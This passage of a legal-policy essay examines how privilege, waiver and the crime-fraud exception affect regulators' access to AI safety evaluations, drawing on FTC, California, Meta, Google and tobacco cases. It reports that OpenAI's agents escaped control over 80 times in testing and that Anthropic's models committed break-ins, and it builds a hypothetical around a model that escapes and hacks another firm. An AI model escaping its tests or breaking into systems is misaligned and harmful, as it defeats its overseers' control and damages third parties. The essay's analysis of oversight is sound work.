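If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce it, and California's attorney general has to ask a state superior court. The judge in an FTC case mainly considers whether the agency has authority to investigate, whether the material is relevant and whether the burden is reasonable. A company that objects to an FTC demand as a whole must first petition the Commission, usually within 20 days, and the petition normally becomes public. A company can withhold particular documents as privileged without a petition, but it must list them.

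No dispute over privilege in these investigations had become public by early December 2026, though one could exist. FTC investigations are normally confidential, and the National Law Review's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* called the 2023 leak of an earlier demand extraordinary. Companies and FTC staff also negotiate privately over withheld documents before either side goes to court.

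The closest thing to a public dispute is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. That passage does not give the reason for the redactions. Privilege would be a surprising reason, because OpenAI had already sent the messages outside the company. It may have wanted to hide victims' names or security weaknesses. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

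According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The office could not tell from that number how serious each case was. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office complained OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions". The lawsuit gives the state more ways to get answers, because each side can now demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

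### The privilege log

The FTC's rules require a company that withholds documents as privileged to list them in a searchable privilege log by the date the documents are due. The lawyer who supervised the review must vouch for the log. Each entry needs enough detail for FTC staff to assess the claim without learning the protected content. If only part of a document is privileged, the company must hand over the rest. A company can lose its claim if the log is too vague.

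Alabama's subpoena has similar rules. OpenAI must give each document's type, date and subject, the names and titles of its author and anyone who helped write it, everyone who received a copy, and the basis for the claim. Suppose the company in the invented case had to log Document B this way.

| What the log must show | Entry for Document B | What the regulator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and date | Report, three weeks before release | The company had the findings before it released the model |
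| Subject | Model behaviour in hacking exercises | Which factual questions to ask the company |
| Author | Testing firm hired by outside counsel | Where to send another subpoena |
| Recipients | Two outside lawyers, general counsel, head of safety | Who knew, and whether the engineers used the report |
| Basis | Legal advice; expected litigation | Whether anyone could really have expected a lawsuit by then |

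A regulator can therefore learn a lot from an accurate privilege log. The FTC could ask the head of safety under oath how often the model escaped, and ask the testing firm for any data it collected before the law firm hired it. A judge could also use the log to reject the privilege claim, for example if it showed that 40 engineers had received the report.

The company writes the description of each withheld document, and a regulator with thousands of entries can challenge only some of them. Companies often ask to list documents by category instead, because logging every email copied to a lawyer takes a lot of work. Agencies sometimes agree, which can save both sides considerable effort. In a safety investigation, the agreement should require test reports to be listed individually, because Document B could otherwise be listed only under a category such as "communications with counsel's consultants".

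### Judges who read the document, and judges who may not

If the parties cannot agree, a federal judge can read the disputed document privately (*in camera*), without showing it to the regulator. This is the most direct way to settle a claim, but it is slow when there are many documents, and the judge may not know how much of a test report an engineer would have needed anyway.

The FTC's dispute with the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim shows how slow it can be to resolve a privilege claim. In 2009 the agency issued a subpoena about the settlement of a patent case, and the company withheld documents including financial analyses that its staff had prepared for its general counsel. A magistrate judge reviewed documents privately, and the case went to the D.C. Circuit twice. In 2018 that court upheld the attorney-client privilege claim, in another opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, because getting legal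 advice had been one of the significant purposes of the analyses. A regulator that needs to decide next month whether a model is safe to use cannot wait nine years, and the developer would probably have withdrawn the model by then.

California's state courts, where the attorney general is suing OpenAI, have a stricter rule. A judge there generally may not order a party to reveal a communication so that the judge can decide whether lawyer-client privilege covers it. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), which concerned a law firm's opinion letter on whether some of Costco's managers were entitled to overtime pay. The trial judge had sent the letter to a referee, who blacked out the legal advice and left some of the factual parts for the employees who were suing. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covered the whole letter, and that the judge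 should not have ordered either the review or the partial disclosure.

Judges in such cases rely on evidence about the relationship and the circumstances, such as who hired the testing firm and when. California does let a judge inspect some material that a company withholds as work product, though not a lawyer's own impressions or opinions. A judge in a San Francisco court may therefore be able to read Document B if the company claims only work-product protection, but probably not if it claims that the report was a confidential message to its lawyers.

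### Files that investigators already have

In a search, unlike the usual process, investigators hold the files before anyone has sorted them. American prosecutors often use a filter team of government lawyers and agents who do not work on the case. The team removes privileged documents and passes the rest to the investigators.

Courts disagree about how far to trust filter teams. In 2006 the Sixth Circuit refused to let a filter team do the first review of documents the government had subpoenaed but did not yet have, because the privilege holders could do their own review and a filter team might make mistakes or leak. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit objected to a filter team's review of emails seized from a Baltimore law firm. Almost all of one lawyer's roughly 52,000 seized emails had nothing to do with the client under investigation, and the judges thought a court, not the prosecutors' colleagues,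 should decide what was privileged.

A judge can also appoint an independent reviewer, known as a special master. After FBI agents searched the home and office of Michael Cohen, then Donald Trump's lawyer, in April 2018, a New York judge appointed a retired federal judge, who finished the review in about four months. Independent review costs more, but it reassures the client more than a promise that two groups of prosecutors will not talk to each other.

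Other countries give this role to different people. England's Serious Fraud Office uses independent barristers, and in 2016 the High Court allowed the office's own technical staff to first separate possibly privileged files by keyword, as long as the investigators did not see them. Swiss law lets the holder demand that the authorities seal the files, and prosecutors who want to open them must apply to a court within 20 days or give them back. Japan's competition authority uses its own officials from outside the investigation to check specially marked files.

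| Situation | Who sees a disputed document first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FTC demand | The company's lawyers | A federal judge, who may read it privately |
| California subpoena or lawsuit | The company's lawyers | A state judge, who usually may not read a lawyer-client communication |
| American search warrant | A filter team, a special master or the company's lawyers, depending on the court | A judge |
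| Serious Fraud Office search in England | Technical staff, then an independent barrister | The barrister first, and a court if the client objects |
| Swiss criminal search | Nobody, because the files stay sealed | A court |
| European Commission competition inspection | Nobody, if the company objects and the copy goes into a sealed envelope | The Commission first, then the EU courts |

The Commission is unusual in that it both investigates and is the first to rule on the claim. The sealed envelope procedure from the Akzo Nobel case limits the risk this creates. If the company agrees, the hearing officer, an official outside the investigating team, can also examine the document and suggest a solution.

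### Why showing a document to one agency can expose it to everyone

A company may want to stop resisting and show the regulator its report, particularly if the report is reassuring. In the United States this is risky because, as A&O Shearman's *Legal Privilege In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains, lawyer-client privilege generally ends when the client discloses a communication to outsiders, and the loss may extend to other documents on the same subject. Disclosure ends work-product protection only if the material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one, but a regulator investigating a company usually counts as an opponent.

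Companies have asked courts to recognise "selective waiver", under which a client could show a privileged document to an agency and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1978. Diversified Industries, a metals company, had hired a law firm to investigate whether it had bribed its customers' purchasing staff, and it gave the resulting report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. A customer then sued and asked for the report. The full court held that Diversified had waived the privilege only for the SEC, because a broader waiver might discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

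Almost every other federal appeals court that has considered selective waiver has rejected it. The most thorough decision concerned Qwest, a telephone company under investigation for its accounting. Qwest gave the SEC and the Department of Justice more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents and withheld another 390,000. Shareholders suing Qwest asked for the documents the agencies had received, and in 2006 the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, ruled that they could have them. Qwest had argued that companies would not cooperate without selective waiver, but it had cooperated itself when most courts had already refused to recognise the doctrine. Its confidentiality agreements also left the agencies broad freedom to use and share the documents.

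*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) is the most important decision for OpenAI and Anthropic because the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind the federal courts in California. The case arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman between DC Comics and the heirs of Superman's creators. The heirs' lawyer had asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft of his files, and gave them copies after receiving a subpoena and a promise of confidentiality. DC Comics demanded the same documents and won. The judges reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to be frank with their lawyers, not to encourage people to help the government, and that a private promise of confidentiality could not affect someone who had never agreed to it. They also noted that Congress's 2008 rule on waiver did not include selective waiver, which would keep documents shared with the government privileged against everyone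 else, although the drafters had considered it.

Briefing an agency orally can still waive protection. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida held that a law firm had lost work-product protection for interview notes after its lawyers summarised them aloud to SEC staff. Telling an agency the underlying facts does not waive privilege, because privilege never covered them. The Department of Justice therefore gives companies credit for disclosing facts without requiring them to waive privilege. But when a lawyer reads from notes, the facts are hard to separate from the protected material.

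A company can also lose privilege by relying on advice it refuses to show. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ruled in a copyright case that OpenAI had waived privilege over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data taken from a pirate library, as Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) reports. Wang objected that OpenAI had given a reason for the deletion and later called that reason privileged. OpenAI said it would appeal. A developer that tells the public its lawyers' investigation found a model safe, and then withholds the investigation, would invite the same objection.

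### Agreements and statutes that limit the loss

English courts let a client waive privilege for one recipient and one purpose. In 1988 the Court of Appeal held that British Coal could still claim privilege against a contractor it was suing, even though it had given the documents to the police for a criminal investigation. In 2015 the High Court reached a similar result for the bank RBS, which had shown privileged papers to regulators on terms that preserved its rights. The terms let the regulators share or publish the papers in some circumstances, but RBS could still withhold them from a property company that was suing it. The client should agree on such terms before sending anything, because privilege is hard to claim once a document is no longer confidential.

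Since 2006, a federal law (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)) has done the same for American banks. Giving information to a banking regulator in the course of supervision does not waive privilege against anyone else. The law works partly because bank examiners see much confidential material anyway and want banks to be open with them. It can't create a privilege, though, so it could not protect Capital One's unprivileged report on its data breach, which the bank had sent to four regulators.

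The FTC is not a banking regulator, so the statute does not help an AI developer that answers an FTC demand. Some state laws have narrower clauses. Virginia's privacy law requires companies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, and provides that giving an assessment to the attorney general on request does not waive privilege. Colorado's 2024 AI act had a similar clause for documents that developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems had to show the attorney general. That act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, not with models that escape from tests. Colorado's legislature postponed the act to the end of June 2026, and Simpson reported in April, in *xAI v. Bonta*, that Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block its enforcement. The clause is therefore more useful as a model for other legislators than as protection developers can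 rely on.

State clauses of this kind also do not always bind federal courts, which apply federal privilege law to claims under federal statutes. Under the 2008 federal rule, those courts must respect state waiver law for disclosures made "in a state proceeding", but it is debatable whether that covers answers to an attorney general's questions before any lawsuit.

### Document B during a lawsuit

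Suppose the company in the invented case releases its model, and a few months later the model breaks into another firm's computers. The victim sues in a federal court in California, and the FTC opens an investigation. Document B describes the earlier escapes but concludes that the company's new safeguards had stopped them. The company wants the FTC to read the report, which the company's lawyers can reasonably claim is privileged.

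If the company sends B to the FTC, the victim will probably get it too under *Pacific Pictures*. The victim can then quote its description of the escapes as proof that the company was warned. The victim may also ask for Document C, the law firm's letter about the report. Under the federal rule of 2008, disclosing one document to a federal agency waives privilege over others on the same subject only if the disclosure was intentional and fairness requires the court to consider them together. A company that shows the FTC a reassuring report but withholds its lawyers' doubts about it would struggle to argue that the court should consider the two separately.

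A confidentiality agreement with the FTC would keep officials from sharing the report, but it would not stop the victim from demanding the company's own copy. The company also could not count on the Eighth Circuit's more generous rule, since the victim chose the court. The company's position would be slightly better in New York. The Second Circuit rejected selective waiver in 1993 for a company that had volunteered a memorandum to the SEC, but it left open whether a confidentiality agreement might preserve work-product protection.

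The company could refuse and let the FTC take it to court. If a judge ordered it to produce the report over its objection, other courts would normally not treat that as a waiver. But a judge who thought the report was privileged would not order the company to produce it, and a company that wants to cooperate would first have to refuse. Federal judges can also order that a disclosure connected with a case before them does not waive privilege in any other proceeding. The victim would oppose such an order in its own lawsuit, and a voluntary briefing of the FTC is only loosely connected to that case.

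Most lawyers would probably advise the company to withhold Document B and instead give the FTC Document A, the raw logs, which are not privileged, along with a new account of the escapes and repairs written by its engineers. The victim can get both, which weakens the company's position somewhat, but the lawyers' analysis stays confidential. The FTC gets an account written after the lawsuit began, by people who knew that the victim would read it. It cannot compare that account with what the testing firm said before the release.

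In London, the same company could send B to a British regulator under a limited waiver if the report was privileged there. The company should still hesitate, because the victim could tell the California judge that it had voluntarily shown the report to a government agency, and the judge might apply the American waiver rule even though the disclosure was made in England.

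## When lawyers are used to hide safety findings

Companies often have a legitimate reason to withhold a testing firm's report from a regulator, since anyone suing them may be able to get a report they share. But some companies have brought lawyers into research, or copied them on everyday messages, mainly to keep outsiders from reading the findings or the messages. The tobacco industry did this for decades, until a court ordered it to release tens of thousands of documents it had claimed were privileged.

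### Research that lawyers chose

From the 1950s, American cigarette makers paid for health research through a joint body, later named the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of scientists approved most of the grants, but the companies' lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects", partly to produce results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. In 1985 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson proposed removing biological studies from the company's research files as "deadwood", perhaps to send them to its British parent, and suggested that staff make no notes or lists of what they removed. The motive was to avoid liability. After Babel's *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties*, an opinion piece, recalls that the industry lawyer Ernest Pepples considered an "honesty option" of admitting that smoking killed people, and accepted that this would expose the companies to catastrophic liability.

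Minnesota and a health insurer sued the cigarette makers in 1994. The companies claimed privilege over far more papers than a judge could read, so Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick had a special master sort them into categories and read samples. In March 1998 he ordered the release of about 39,000 documents. He applied the crime-fraud exception and found that the companies had claimed privilege in bad faith over scientific papers that contained no legal advice. The US Supreme Court refused to delay the release, and the companies settled that May for more than $6 billion. Ruling by category made the review possible but probably exposed some genuine legal advice.

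In *United States v. Philip Morris*, the federal government's racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler held in 2006 that the tobacco companies had for decades deceived the public about smoking. She found that their lawyers had told scientists what research to do and what to avoid, vetted their papers, and made baseless privilege claims. Fitzpatrick had considered the lawyers' role to decide who could read the documents, whereas Kessler treated it as part of the fraud.

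### How the crime-fraud exception works

The crime-fraud exception removes privilege from communications that a client used to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Judge Yvonne Williams set out the test in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, her October 2025 ruling against Meta in Washington, D.C. The party challenging the privilege must show that the client sought a lawyer's help with a crime or fraud and misused the lawyer's advice or services.

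Privilege can be lost even if the lawyer did not know about the client's plan, because what matters is the client's purpose. Advice about a past crime stays privileged, but help with a continuing or future one does not. An AI company may ask its lawyers in confidence whether it broke the law when its model escaped, but it may not use them to help convince a regulator that the escape never happened.

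Courts differ on how much proof they require. In Washington, the challenger needs probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a reasonable and prudent person to believe that the communications furthered a crime or fraud. The federal appeals court for California has required a preponderance of the evidence in civil cases, meaning the exception more likely than not applies.

In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that before a federal judge may privately read disputed documents, an opponent alleging fraud must offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the documents might reveal a crime or fraud. A regulator may find even this low threshold difficult to meet, because it has not read the document and a privilege log entry such as "report on model behaviour" gives no hint of fraud. It would need other evidence, perhaps a former employee's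 account or a public statement that the test logs contradict.

The crime-fraud exception removes privilege only from communications that themselves furthered the wrongdoing. In *Arden Row Assets, LLC v. IRS* (2025), as summarised by the Department of Justice, the plaintiffs argued that the tax agency had lost its privilege by backdating a record, and the judge disagreed. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California applied the exception to some emails of John Eastman, a lawyer who advised Donald Trump after the 2020 election, but only to those that had furthered a plan to disrupt Congress's count of the votes or a conspiracy to defraud.

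### Four documents at Meta

Williams's case concerned four sets of messages between Meta researchers, dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when the company already faced lawsuits over harm to young users. The District of Columbia's lawyers found the messages in files that Meta had handed over, and Meta then claimed privilege and took them back. Two sets recounted advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The last concerned a presentation to executives about the harmful content that teenagers saw.

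After reading the messages privately, Williams assumed that they were privileged. She rejected the District's arguments that Meta had lost protection through a poor privilege log or by publicly denying that it buried research. But Washington's exception also covers misconduct that is incompatible with the adversary system, and she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability during a lawsuit. She did not decide whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

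Within three months, two California courts considered the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the federal ruling, which accepted that the exception could cover a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly (spoliation) but found no such advice here. Meta's researchers had discussed changing the wording of the study proposal but had not changed it. They had changed the slides for the executives, but Meta still had the versions from before the lawyers commented. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions and left the plaintiffs free to try again if they turned out not to exist.

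The other ruling came from a state court in Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the court held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of using "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She said the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud. The Chamber, a business federation that supported Meta's appeal, objected that on this reasoning a company could lose privilege whenever an opponent alleged fraud, and that Williams had refused to consider sworn statements from the employees. The second objection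 seems stronger. In 1992 a federal appeals court set aside a similar ruling against tobacco companies, partly because the judge had not given them a proper chance to answer the evidence.

Washington, D.C.'s highest court let Williams's order stand on 16 July 2026. Meta had asked for mandamus, an exceptional order correcting a lower court, but had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to it (Varona, 2026, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision does not mean the court endorsed her reasoning.

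The California federal approach probably serves a safety regulator better, even though it leaves the lawyers' messages privileged. Successive drafts show what the researchers found and what somebody took out, while the messages mainly explain why it was removed. But comparing drafts works only if the finding reached a draft, and a researcher who has learned what the lawyers dislike may never write it down.

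The messages about the slides came out anyway, and in August 2026 lawyers for four states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about them in a federal court in Oakland. According to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), the messages referred to lawyers' advice to restrict the data he would see in order to limit his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known of the exchange, and that it made sense for the staff to want the presentation to be accurate. He agreed that a lawyer would be a less qualified designer than a product designer. The advice concerned what the company's own decision-maker would learn, which matters for safety whether or not a regulator asks for the same data.

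### Why the exception catches so few cases

Most advice lawyers give about risky research is lawful. The Chamber's brief describes lawyers who tell staff not to present a guess as the company's conclusion, or to avoid writing "this is negligence" in their notes. Such advice can make a report more accurate, but it can also remove a correct and alarming sentence, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which has happened. Anyone challenging privilege must prove that the client meant to break the law, and wanting to look better in court is not enough.

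The Oakland judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, avoided much of this difficulty by asking what the lawyers had been doing. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she considers lawyers' comments on research in progress to be business advice, which is not privileged. She refused to stop a former Meta researcher from testifying that in-house lawyers had pressed him to change his findings, and said she would rule on each communication separately. Her approach applies the primary-purpose test and requires no finding of fraud, but a company can try to satisfy that test by planning ahead.

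In the hypothetical case of the escaped model, most American courts would probably apply the exception only to the last two of these acts.

| What the company's lawyer does | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Suggests "reached the internet" in place of "escaped"; the company keeps the first draft | No |
| Advises against further tests | No, unless it is part of a plan to deceive someone |
| Takes the escapes out of the slides for the executive who approves the release; the company keeps the original | Probably not in California; possibly in Washington if lawsuits are under way |
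| Tells staff to delete the logs after a subpoena arrives | Yes |
| Drafts a statement to a regulator that the company knows is false | Yes, even if the lawyer believed it |

The second act may do the most harm to safety because it leaves nothing to disclose. A duty to test, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, addresses it better than any exception to privilege would.

### Lawyers copied on ordinary messages

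Claiming too much privilege is much more common than suppressing research, and it is seldom fraud. In a programme called Communicate with Care, Google trained employees to add a lawyer, a privilege label and a request for advice to written messages on sensitive subjects. In 2022 the Justice Department, which was suing Google over its search monopoly, complained that the lawyers often never replied. Google answered that it taught employees about privilege, as other American companies do, and had produced more than four million documents in the case.

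When Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, he wrote that the company had trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create "bad" evidence. He imposed no sanctions because they would not have changed his decision on liability. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over its advertising technology, said its misuse of privilege might be sanctionable but also saw no need for sanctions. Both judges had enough other evidence to decide their cases, which a regulator that depends on a few test reports might lack.

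In 2022, during its monopoly case against Meta, the FTC reported that the company had conceded that more than half of a sample of its privilege claims were unfounded, according to Law & Crime's *Judge Orders Meta to Review Privilege Claims After FTC Reported 'Shocking' Concession*. Judge James Boasberg ordered Meta to review 2,500 more entries, which the FTC put at less than 1% of Meta's claims. Meta had called the request inappropriate and burdensome.

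The same problem came up in the litigation over young users. By March 2026 Meta had taken more than 73,841 documents off its privilege logs and produced them months after evidence-gathering had closed, according to Atkins's *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (2026). In September plaintiffs' lawyers cited promotional Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, as a sign of the company's attitude. Gonzalez Rogers ordered a new review of 300 documents that day, according to Atkins's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* (2026).

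In October Meta agreed to a much larger review under a special master. Atkins's *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (2026) reports that the judge had refused to let Meta use an AI tool to recheck the 170,000 disputed documents. By mid-November Meta had decided that it had wrongly withheld or redacted about 93% of the documents it had rechecked, according to a plaintiffs' filing reported in Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026). That figure includes documents that were redacted too heavily as well as those withheld entirely. Meta says it acted in good faith, and in March it described the documents released after its earlier review as a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million it had produced.

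### Re-review, sanctions and adverse inference

Judges usually respond to excessive privilege claims by making the company check its work again. In a case against Apple, Magistrate Judge Westmore (2026) faced challenges to tens of thousands of privilege log entries and lacked the resources to read them. She told the parties to discuss appointing a special master. If that failed, Apple would have 21 days to serve a better log. A second review does get documents released, but late. The plaintiffs suing Meta received tens of thousands of files three months before a trial, more than a year and a half after they were due.

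Financial sanctions add some deterrence. In a privacy case, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accused Facebook and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, of "delay, misdirection, and frivolous arguments" and ordered them to pay about $925,000, a small sum for a company of Facebook's size (*Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions*).

A judge can also let the jury draw an adverse inference, which means it may assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. In Epic Games' 2023 case against Google, the judge gave this instruction because Google had let employees' chats delete automatically. The federal rule on lost electronic evidence applies only if the evidence can't be restored or replaced, so it fits badly when a company has kept a document but wrongly called it privileged. The plaintiffs suing Meta have therefore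 asked the judge instead to tell the jury about Meta's conduct and to limit Meta's ability to contest how they use the documents it produced late. Meta calls the motion a litigation tactic that exploits routine disputes.

### AI developers

None of these rulings concerns a safety evaluation of an AI model. *Kadrey v. Meta* involves an AI developer, but its plaintiffs are authors suing over the use of their books to train Meta's models. They invoked the crime-fraud exception, and in February 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria (2025) ordered Meta to submit disputed documents for private review. A magistrate judge later read another disputed document, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order*. The New York ruling that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' messages also came in a copyright case.

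This is weak evidence that AI developers do not hide test results in this way, because outsiders would rarely notice. The District's lawyers knew of the messages at Meta only because the company handed them over. AI developers have a similar motive now that they face lawsuits and investigations over their models' behaviour. Their lawyers also help decide what they write about their tests.

AI testing differs, though, because a lawyer cannot soften a test log as easily as a researcher's draft, and the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to test them. Some developers have also published damaging findings unprompted, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins. But Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary standards, which gives companies a reason both to publicise their tests and to control what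 the tests show.

Lawyers could more easily influence which tests the company runs, how it scores them and what goes into the summary for the person who approves the release. The Instagram slides are the closest parallel to that summary. A regulator could check for such editing without reading legal advice, by asking for every draft of the summary and comparing the drafts with the logs.

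## Should safety evaluations be protected?

Courts decide whether to protect a safety evaluation mostly by looking at what lawyers did with it, and they rarely ask whether secrecy makes anyone safer. Legislators have asked that question about lenders that check themselves for discrimination, hospitals that report their mistakes and factories that audit their own pollution. They reached different answers, and there is some evidence on how each one worked.

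### The case for protection

The argument for letting a developer withhold its evaluations has three premises:

1. A company will test harder and write more honestly if nobody can use the results against it.
2. A company that finds something dangerous needs legal advice, and its lawyers cannot advise on a finding they have not seen.
3. Regulators can get the facts elsewhere, so they lose little.

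The premise about legal advice is true, but a lawyer can read a test report in confidence and write a confidential reply even if the regulator can see the report. The premise therefore supports protecting Documents C and D, the law firm's letter and its copy. It supports protecting Document B, the testing firm's report, only if the lawyers needed a test that the company would not otherwise have run.

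The argument for protection depends mostly on the premise that it encourages candour. *The 6D effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a written warning makes a company much more likely to be liable when something goes wrong, so companies often avoid discussing risks in writing. The lawyers who edited Meta's research on teenagers seem to have had the same worry. But the post's main point is that this liability also makes companies more careful, because even one email about a danger gives them a reason to act on it. If privilege covered that email, an engineer would feel freer to write it, but the company would also be freer to ignore it, which the argument for protection leaves out.

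There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits deters AI developers from testing. The leading companies test their major models without any special privilege, and Anthropic voluntarily published break-ins by its models. Fear of lawsuits may still have led companies to skip particular tests or cut sentences from reports, which outsiders would not see. A proper study would compare developers with and without legal protection, but this is difficult because a handful of companies work under much the same law.

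### When the test is the only record

Opponents of protection argue that regulators may have no other way to get the facts, because the evaluation may be the only record of what a model did and outsiders may be unable to repeat it. They also argue that the public's interest in learning of a severe risk outweighs the company's interest in secrecy.

A recent American case shows how privilege can keep test data from being disclosed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software is more likely to reject people who are Black, disabled or over forty. They asked for the company's bias tests. According to a 2025 order in the case from the Northern District of California, they argued that any privilege covered only communications about the data, not the underlying facts, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Upjohn*. Workday replied that its lawyers had curated the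 data.

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday in a dispute over privilege. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she relied on the company's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. She also held that Workday did not waive privilege over its bias tests by mentioning them in a fact sheet for customers.

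The applicants had trouble finding a substitute. They asked for the data of people who had applied to Workday's customers, but Beeler held that Workday did not control that data. Some of the outside parties they subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday. They did win Workday's reports on its own workforce, which give some information about Workday as an employer but are a poor replacement for a test of the software.

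*Mobley* is one magistrate judge's ruling, and it concerned a test for unlawful discrimination, which has an obvious legal purpose. A developer could not easily extend it to Document A, the raw logs, because a standard set of hacking exercises lacks an obvious legal purpose. But the ruling is much closer to AI testing than the copyright ruling on OpenAI, and it weakens the claim that privilege never hides facts.

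It is also hard for outsiders to repeat a test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what an evaluator may need, including the exact version of the model, a copy without its safeguards, and access to its internal workings. Developers have commercial or security reasons to keep all of these private. A company may even have an incentive to release a different version from the one tested, in which case the results of a careful outside test would be about the wrong model.

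Independent researchers have had even less access. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws, and that some researchers had lost their accounts for such testing, even when done in good faith. At the time, no company offered reproducible evaluations of its safeguards. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on algorithm audits, describes companies threatening auditors with legal action and lobbying against their access.

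The European Commission is better placed than American agencies because it can run its own tests on the model, though these might still miss a rare escape. The agencies have no comparable power, so they lose more when evaluations are privileged.

Countries differ on whether a severe risk can outweigh privilege. English courts do not weigh risk against privilege. In 1995 the House of Lords refused to set privilege aside even for a man on trial for murder who wanted to see what another suspect had told his own lawyers. Canada allows an exception for public safety. In the leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a defence lawyer had hired a psychiatrist to examine a client accused of a violent sexual assault, and the client described plans to kidnap and kill other women. When the psychiatrist learned that the sentencing judge would not see his findings, he went to court for permission to disclose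 them. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed it because the risk to an identifiable group was clear, the feared harm was death or serious injury, and the danger was imminent.

The testing firm that wrote Document B is in a similar position to that psychiatrist. But the escape in the invented case harmed nobody, and the Canadian exception would probably not apply. It might apply if the report found that a model due for release the next day would attack hospital networks. Many of the gravest risks from AI have no identifiable victim or date, so an exception written for a case about one dangerous man would not cover them.

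### The courts and self-criticism

Companies have also asked American judges to create a separate privilege for honest self-examination, whether or not a lawyer is involved. The idea began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case over a patient's death. The plaintiff asked for the minutes of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed the treatment. A federal judge in Washington refused to order their release without exceptional necessity, because doctors would not criticise each other frankly if their remarks could be disclosed in a lawsuit. Others then argued for extending the idea. *Unconscious Bias and Self-Critical Analysis* (Pollard, 1999), for example, proposes a qualified privilege for employers examining their own record on equal opportunity.

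Courts have been reluctant to extend the privilege for self-critical analysis. In FTC v. TRW (1980), the credit-reporting company TRW tried to withhold an outside consultant's study of its system from the FTC. The D.C. Circuit observed that courts had uniformly refused such a privilege when a government agency wanted the documents. A developer who claimed it over an AI safety evaluation in answer to an FTC demand would face the same objection.

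In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered the argument that candour depends on confidentiality. Rosalie Tung complained of discrimination after the university denied her tenure, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) demanded the confidential peer reviews of her work. The university predicted that disclosure would make reviewers less frank. The Court ruled unanimously for the EEOC. It considered the prediction speculative and suggested that some reviewers might instead support their opinions with specific examples. It also noted that Congress had given the EEOC broad access to evidence without creating such a privilege, and that the reviews might contain the evidence of discrimination.

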